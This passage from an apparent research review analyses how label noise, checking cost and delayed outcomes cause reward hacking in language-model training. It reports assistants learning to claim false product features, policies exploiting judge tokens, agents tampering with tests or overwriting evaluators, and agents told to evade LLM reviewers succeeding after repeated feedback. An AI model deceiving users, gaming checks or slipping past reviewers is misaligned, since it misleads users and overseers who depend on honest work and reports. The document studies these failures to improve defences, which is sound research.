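In one condition, a larger language model judged the assistant immediately after the conversation. In the other, it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the purchased television had 8K resolution. The 7-billion-parameter assistant trained with reinforcement learning on immediate feedback ended with an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. When it was trained on hindsight feedback instead, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18.

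Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to talk to an 8-billion-parameter assistant trained with one kind of feedback or the other.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked both assistants equally at first. A developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

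This is strong evidence that early judgments can mislead, but the failure looks like exploitation rather than extremal divergence. The assistant trained on immediate feedback learned to claim that products had features they lacked. In the simulations, its true utility fell steadily as satisfaction rose, without the initial improvement that lag should produce. The immediate evaluator had to predict how the purchase would turn out, and the assistant could influence that prediction.

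The experiment varied what the evaluator knew, not how long the outcome took, so delay was not really the cause either. The true features were in a table throughout training, and a checker with access to it could have caught the false claims at once. In this respect the experiment resembles the hidden error messages studied by Lang and colleagues.

The remedy is still useful for tasks with real delays, because simulating an outcome takes seconds. It works best when the simulator doesn't see the assistant's claims, so that the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating. Even a weak simulator helped. When the 7-billion-parameter assistant's own base model simulated the outcomes, true utility after reinforcement learning was 0.12, slightly below the 0.18 with a model ten times as large. But a shop is easy to simulate when the product's features are already recorded, and nobody has a comparable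 simulator for the effects of medical advice over ten years.

Liang and colleagues also derive how far ahead an evaluator needs to look. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, what happens after N steps can account for at most a share γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between two policies. With γ = 0.9, that limit is 31% after 10 steps and 0.5% after 50. With γ = 0.99, it is still 60% after 50 steps. Looking only a short way ahead is therefore safe only if late consequences matter little, which is doubtful for most tasks where delay is a worry.

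### Labelling the outputs that training will favour

A different remedy is to label the outputs that the policy is likely to produce later. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) studied the case where developers can afford only a few expert labels and use them to correct a judge model before training against it. Developers often label typical outputs of the initial policy. This can leave the judge's worst errors uncorrected, because training may favour outputs that the initial policy almost never produces.

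Their simplified model has one good output and K bad ones that the judge overrates. Suppose there are 100 bad outputs and the initial policy produces each of them once in 10,000 answers, so the judge rates 99% of that policy's answers correctly. A sample of 1,000 answers will include only nine or ten different bad outputs, so about 90 will remain overrated. If training then makes each of those 90 outputs 1,000 times as likely relative to the good output, about 90% of the trained policy's answers will be bad.

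Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. The loss from training on the corrected judge is at most proportional to the product of two quantities:

- the variance of the judge's remaining error on the kind of outputs that the experts labelled
- the coverage factor, which is the largest ratio between how often a possible trained policy produces an output and how often the labelling sample contains it

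Collecting more labels of the same kind reduces the error but not the coverage factor. "Envelope sampling" reduces the coverage factor by drawing outputs from a policy trained against the uncorrected judge and giving extra weight to the rarer ones. In the example, finding all the bad outputs with 95% probability would take about 1,500 labels collected this way, compared with about 76,000 labels of typical outputs. The method also did better in experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, where correcting the judge with typical outputs left the reward hacking in place.

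The theory assumes that the judge is already fairly close to the truth, which a developer usually can't verify. It was also developed to address the price of labels rather than delay. But delay would cause extremal divergence through the same mechanism, since late outcomes are labels on the typical outputs of an old policy. The result supports the view that such labels can miss the errors that matter, and that more of them may not help.

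Envelope sampling could also shorten the lag. A developer could train a trial policy against the current reward model, collect its outputs, and start waiting for their outcomes before training the real policy. This is harmless for clinical notes, which an expert only has to read, but for medical advice someone would have to follow recommendations that the developer already suspects are bad.

### Training on forecasts that have already resolved

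Forecasting is a weaker test of delay than it seems, because developers train models on past events instead of waiting for new outcomes. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used 10,000 real and 90,000 synthetic questions about events that had already happened, and gave the model only news articles from before each prediction date. Its best system, which combined seven training runs, had a Brier score of 0.190. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

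In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on more than 2,100 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The model searched for its own evidence, while filters blocked anything published after the cutoff. Calibration improved by 30–40%, and search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. The model outperformed all four frontier models the team tested in the same setup.

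These successes are evidence against a simple link between delay and failure. But forecasting is unusual in that the forecast normally has no effect on the event, and the successes depend on this. Once an election is over, we can score any forecast against the result, so the labels don't go out of date as the policy changes. With medical advice, by contrast, a patient's recovery on a low dose doesn't tell us what a high dose would have done. Delay should therefore matter only when the outcome depends on the policy's output.

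*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that after enough passes through the data, forecasting models may make predictions close to 0% or 100%, and it suggests stopping early. The model is more likely to be memorizing individual answers instead of learning how to weigh evidence than to be overoptimizing, though the two look similar. For an event with a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21 and a forecast of 100% has one of 0.30, where lower is better. Extreme predictions therefore score worse on new questions and better only on questions whose answers the model has memorized. Afifi and colleagues used each question only once, which should reduce this risk.

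Testing a forecasting model on past events can also overstate its accuracy. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that resolved questions may appear in a model's pretraining data, in which case the model might have memorized the answers. The survey adds that one model, trained on tens of thousands of questions generated from news, has not been tested in expert tournaments or with real money.

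### An experiment that varies only the delay

None of these studies varied the delay while holding label noise and checking cost fixed, and there appears to be no published training curve from such an experiment. Wolf and colleagues' repeated-round experiments come closest because they compared old labels with fresh ones, but the fresh labels arrived immediately.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. A team could repeat the gold reward model experiment but withhold each label from the reward model for a fixed number of training steps. Only this delay would vary between runs, while the number, accuracy and cost of the labels stayed the same. If lag causes extremal divergence, longer delays should make the gold score peak earlier and at a lower level, and pausing training until the labels arrive should remove the difference. To test the effect of early outcomes separately, the team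 could release labels for some kinds of prompt sooner than for others.

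## Where the dimensions overlap and the links cross

An experiment can vary delay while holding noise and cost fixed, but real tasks rarely differ in only one of the three. Developers can also trade one difficulty for another. To grade medical advice, they could wait years for patients' outcomes, pay specialists to study each answer for an hour, or collect quick ratings that often disagree. The same task's label noise, checking cost and resolution delay therefore depend partly on how the developer chooses to grade it.

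### Exchanging one difficulty for another

Judges agree less often when they hurry. Suppose that judges who take ten minutes are right 90% of the time and judges who take two minutes are right 75% of the time. If their errors are independent, two careful judges disagree on 18% of answers and two hurried judges disagree on 37.5%. A developer who saw only the second figure might conclude that the task is subjective, even though longer checks would remove about half of the disagreement.

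Adding judges can also reduce label noise, but it raises the checking cost. A single clinician's rating of answers about connective tissue diseases had an intraclass correlation of 0.109. If the clinicians' errors are independent, reaching 0.8 takes the average of 33 ratings per answer. Adding judges doesn't remove errors they share. *Sherlock* (2025), a study of how to verify the steps in AI agents' work, reports that costlier verifiers were not always more accurate, and that extra checks sometimes lowered accuracy by introducing conflicting judgments.

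A developer can also exchange delay for cost and noise by paying experts to predict an outcome instead of waiting for it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* includes waiting in the cost of verifying because waiting is itself an expense.

There is some evidence that different kinds of checkability are correlated. For 28 tasks, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) estimates how much of people's shared preference can be put into words and how much can be verified. These two shares are related to the three difficulties but not the same as them. Their rank correlation was 0.63 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.85). Part of this correlation is automatic, because the share that can be put into words includes the share that can be verified. On 23 of the tasks, the correlation was 0.84. Randomly shuffling the part that can be put into words but not verified still gave an average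 correlation of 0.67.

Hard problems could also increase both verifier errors and cheating, without either causing the other. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers that rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. In the inspection model, difficulty makes cheating more attractive because honest work succeeds less often.

This overlap can lead a researcher to blame the wrong difficulty. Suppose that half of all tasks are expensive to check, and that policies exploit the checker on 60% of the expensive tasks and 20% of the cheap ones. Label noise has no effect on exploitation, but judges often disagree on 80% of the expensive tasks and 20% of the cheap ones. Policies will then exploit the checker on 52% of the tasks with frequent disagreement and 28% of the rest. A researcher who recorded only disagreement would find that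 it predicts exploitation, although the whole effect is due to checking cost. The comparison of judge models by Mahmoud and colleagues has a similar problem, because the cheaper judge also agreed less with the reference panel.

### Nine possible links

Three difficulties and three effects give nine possible links. The hypothesis is that the three on the diagonal of this table exist. "Experimental" means an experiment produced the effect by changing something close to the difficulty. "Theoretical" means only an argument or a calculation supports the link.

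| Difficulty | Regressional | Adversarial | Extremal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise | Experimental: choosing by a noisy score also selects lucky errors | Theoretical: a few wrong labels can make a reward model overrate something the policy can produce | Experimental: a reward model trained on wrong labels can mislead once outputs change |
| Checking cost | Experimental: with fewer labels, more of the score gain is false | Experimental: a policy learns to produce bad outputs that a cheap check accepts | Experimental: with fewer labels, overoptimization gets worse |
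| Resolution delay | Theoretical: unrelated events add noise to late outcomes | Experimental: a policy can mislead judges who haven't seen the outcome | Theoretical: the available labels describe an older policy's outputs |

All nine links have some support, which is a problem for the hypothesis because it needs the three links it predicts to have stronger support than the other six. Experiments link label noise to extremal loss as well as regressional loss, since flipped labels caused overoptimization in *AlpacaFarm*. The only experimental support for delay links it to exploitation, which the hypothesis assigns to checking cost.

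Some of the experimental marks overstate the evidence. The experiments on checking cost rarely varied that cost, and the shopping-assistant experiment behind the mark for delay did not vary the delay.

### Why a single curve cannot identify the cause

Very different causes can produce the same curve. Suppose a proxy perfectly ranks 99% of answers, whose true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but gives its highest scores to the remaining 1%, whose true values average only 0.5. Under best-of-n sampling, the proxy score rises throughout, but the expected true value of the selected answer rises from 0.50 with one sample to 0.87 with 10, then falls to 0.68 with 100 and 0.50 with 1,000.

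The top 1% could be ordinary answers whose scores have very large random errors, which would be heavy-tailed noise. They could be answers so long that extra detail no longer helps, which would be a change of regime. Or they could contain a phrase that the checker always accepts, which the policy could learn to exploit. The best-of-n curve depends only on how the proxy ranks the answers and how good they are, so it is the same in all three cases.

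If the verifier makes new errors each time, scoring the same answers again would reveal heavy-tailed noise. Answers that ranked at the top by luck would drop, while overlong answers and answers with the rewarded phrase would stay there. A reward model repeats its errors, so a developer would have to train another one on new labels to run this test. Telling a change of regime from an exploit requires reading the top answers to find what they have in common.

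Plotting the proxy score beside the true reward helps distinguish these failures, but it may not be enough. In the authorization experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, true reward fell with 15% noise, with the rule that invited padding, and with a verifier that checked only the decision. The noisy verifier's score ended at about 0.52, so noise had not inflated it. But the padding rule and the decision-only check both gave nearly perfect scores by the end. The model had learned to pad its answers under the padding rule, whereas it had almost stopped learning under the decision-only check because 137 of the 150 training steps gave it no signal. The number of features cited per answer showed the difference, rising from 6.0 to 7.5 under the padding rule and falling from 6.2 to 4.6 under the decision-only check.

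### What remedies reveal

Developers can sometimes identify the cause of a failure by seeing which remedy works. Averaging judges' scores should help with independent noise, fresh labels should help when outputs are unlike those already labelled, and unpredictable audits should help with exploitation. But each remedy can also help with other problems, so its success is weaker evidence of the cause than it seems.

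If averaging fails, the judges probably share errors. In Kohli's study, nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have produced a correct majority about 94% of the time, but the actual panel was correct only 72.0% of the time. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of such gaps, even when the method had access to the correct answers. The cause is less clear when averaging succeeds. When Coste and colleagues averaged five reward models trained on clean labels, best-of-n no longer overoptimized, although there was no label noise to cancel. The models had probably extrapolated differently to unfamiliar answers, so averaging reduced an extremal loss.

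Fresh labels can also stop an exploit if they expose it. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge model that wrongly approved answers containing certain tokens. Researchers found such tokens and trained the judge to reject them. The average number of false positives during reinforcement learning fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses seen with the original judge recurred. A new search then found other tokens that fooled the improved judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time. An extremal failure should also improve with fresh labels, so the improvement alone wouldn't identify the cause. Finding new tokens that worked so soon after the judge was retrained points to exploitation.

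Audits are the least specific of the three because a trusted verdict corrects noise, covers unfamiliar outputs and exposes tricks. A developer could isolate the effect of unpredictability by keeping the number of audits fixed and comparing random audits with audits that always cover the same features. If only the random audits help, the policy was probably exploiting what the predictable ones missed.

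The choice of outputs to label can matter for other reasons. Gupta and Joshi review a study in which a model trained on its own majority votes and researchers obtained trusted labels for 20% of the problems. The labels prevented a collapse when the researchers targeted the problems, but not when they picked them at random. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using an exact verifier every tenth step turned a plateau into a delay. Preventing a collapse required using it every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the rewarded word.

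Other remedies give little evidence about the cause. Stopping training early can reduce regressional, extremal and adversarial losses alike. So can regularization, which restricts the policy's updates, but it can also fail. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* describes a simulation in which hacks kept becoming more common despite gradient regularization.

One method of correcting the updates for the verifier's error rates assumes that the errors don't depend on the question or the answer. It failed on wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes, even when researchers supplied the true error rates, which suggests that those errors did depend on the question or the answer.

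The case for using remedies as a diagnosis is still mostly theoretical. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested almost every remedy against only one kind of error. Only seven studies had tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

### Reviewers who agree and still miss hacks

*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) provides a test of whether agreement among reviewers is a good sign that a verifier is safe. If it were, reviewers who agree closely would rarely miss a hack, and different reviewers would miss different ones. Huang, Xu and colleagues gave AI agents research tasks and permission to game the scoring. Three language models then read each agent's final code and reported score and voted on whether the agent had earned the result.

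The reviewers agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82. A separate panel, which also saw the results of hidden tests and the agents' accounts of their methods, confirmed 505 hacks. The reviewers had cleared 33 of them, or 6.5%.

The misses became much more common when agents could learn from the reviews. In another experiment, the team told agents to evade the reviewers and gave them up to five attempts, showing them the reviewers' decisions and reasons after each failure. Out of 150 agent-task pairs, 7 got a hack past the reviewers on the first attempt and 56 had by the fifth. Kappa was still 0.76, but it averages over all submissions, including the many obvious hacks that every reviewer caught, so it barely reflects the few that every reviewer missed.

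Replacing the reviewers hardly helped. A second panel of different models missed 44 of the 56 hacks the first panel had missed. If its misses had been independent of the first panel's, at a rate of 6.5%, it would have missed about four. Some of the excess must be because these hacks were harder to spot, since they had already passed one review. But both panels also saw the same limited evidence. When the original reviewers read the full record of the work behind the 33 hacks they had missed in the first experiment, they caught 21.

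The measured miss rate could be too low, because the panel that confirmed the hacks also consisted of language models, and a hack that fooled both panels would not appear in the count. The agents were also asked to evade review, not trained to do it, so the study doesn't show how often training would produce such hacks. But it does show that a developer can't rule them out by measuring agreement.

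### Rival predictors

Four other accounts predict failure from different properties, and each makes predictions that the hypothesis does not.

Gupta and Joshi start from the structure of an error and whether the policy can reach it. They predict that the same task and verifier can lead to different outcomes with different policies. In an experiment they review, researchers gave judges eight biases. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. One attempt to predict such differences uses a phrase's conditional advantage, which has to be measured on the policy's own outputs.

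Arunkumar and colleagues offer a more exact version:

damage ≈ β × s × u.

Here, s is how often the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, and u is the share of training steps in which the rewards within a group differ. The multiplier β was 1.81 for verifiers that overrate explanations and 0.77 for those that underrate them. In a second implementation, the values were 0.57 and 0.18, so the rule can predict which kind of verifier is worse but not how much damage to expect.

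This rule explains results that noise, cost and delay do not. In the audit before training, the verifier with 30% noise ranked the worse explanation higher 31% of the time, compared with 21% for the padding rule. The padding rule also overrated explanations, so both lowered true reward by about the same amount. In the same audit, deleting an important rule from the verifier changed 10% of its decisions but led it to rank the worse explanation higher only 4% of the time. Training against such outdated verifiers did no harm. A verifier can therefore be out of date without causing the divergence that the hypothesis predicts from late information, as long as it still ranks outputs correctly.

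In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the team behind the Qwen models compares verifiers on scalability, faithfulness and robustness. A scalable verifier is cheap enough to use throughout training, a faithful one captures what the user really wants, and a robust one remains accurate as the policy gets better at finding its mistakes. The team argues that most verifiers have only two of these properties:

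| Verifier | Strengths | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Scalable and fairly robust | Cover only part of what the user wants |
| Language-model judges | Scalable and faithful | Stronger policies can exploit them |
| Human experts | Faithful and robust | Too slow and expensive for large-scale training |

Scalability is close to checking cost, but faithfulness and robustness don't match any of the three difficulties. This account predicts that a verifier will stop working as the policy improves, even if the task, the judges and the checking cost stay the same. In the team's software-repair experiments, adding a judge of task quality and a monitor of the agent's behaviour reduced the share of tasks solved by hacking from 28.57% to 0.56%. The share solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

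The same work claims that no fixed reward can stay effective as policies improve. This is too strong, because an exact check of the whole answer to an arithmetic problem stays correct however capable the policy becomes. The claim is more plausible for tasks where every practical check leaves something out. Even on those tasks, a shortcut has to increase the reward to be a problem. The Qwen team found that agents that retrieved a solution from elsewhere passed the tests in 72% of attempts, compared with 60% overall, while those that tampered with the testing system passed in 41%.

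*Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts trouble when AI can cheaply do work that people can't afford to verify. A task that is expensive to verify poses little risk until AI can do it cheaply, at which point competition pushes companies to use the work without checking it. The paper also argues that automating junior jobs will leave fewer people with the experience to become expert checkers. Using AI would then raise the checking cost, which is a fixed property of the task under the hypothesis. These predictions are about how much unverified work people will use, so they don't distinguish between kinds of Goodhart failure. They also come from an economic model, and no training experiment has tested them.

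A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sorts reward hacking by what the policy exploits:

- Surface features, such as length or agreement with the user
- Shortcuts in reasoning, such as inventing an argument for a guessed answer
- The evaluator, for example by writing text that manipulates a judge model
- The environment, for example by rewriting the tests

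The survey predicts that policies will move down this list as they become more capable, even if the task stays the same. It also predicts that a policy that learns one trick may become more likely to use others on different tasks. The list's order is doubtful as a general rule, because Phi-4-mini, a small model, learned to overwrite its own evaluator when given access to it, which suggests that access may matter as much as capability.

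### The missing causal link

None of the three difficulties predicts causal Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treats it as part of regressional Goodhart, which is reasonable when a developer only selects among existing answers. Suppose an answer's length is the sum of its information and its padding, and only information makes it better. If the two vary independently and by the same amount, and both follow bell curves, choosing longer answers brings one unit of information for every two units of length. This looks exactly like regressional loss with a slope of 0.5.

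Reinforcement learning may not preserve that ratio. If padding is easier to learn than information, the policy may add two units of padding and no information, which raises the score without improving the answers. This failure would occur even if the judges agreed about every answer in the original data.

Cost and delay make causal failures more likely, because both encourage developers to use a substitute for the true goal. But developers can't tell from either one whether improving the substitute will improve the goal. The heart drugs in CAST suppressed extra heartbeats, a warning sign, but increased deaths. A faster or cheaper way to count the extra heartbeats would not have changed that.

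To identify causal Goodhart, a developer therefore has to ask separately whether the true goal would improve if the policy changed only the feature that raises its score. The survey's category of surface features comes closest because it covers traits that go with high scores but don't cause success. A developer can test for them by changing one trait at a time. Gupta and Joshi describe such a test on a policy that had trained against a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps. When researchers rephrased the policy's answers, 43% of its reward gain disappeared. If the rephrasing left the reasoning intact, that part of the gain came from wording. For a trait such as length, which sometimes improves an answer, the developer would also need trusted scores for the longer and shorter versions.
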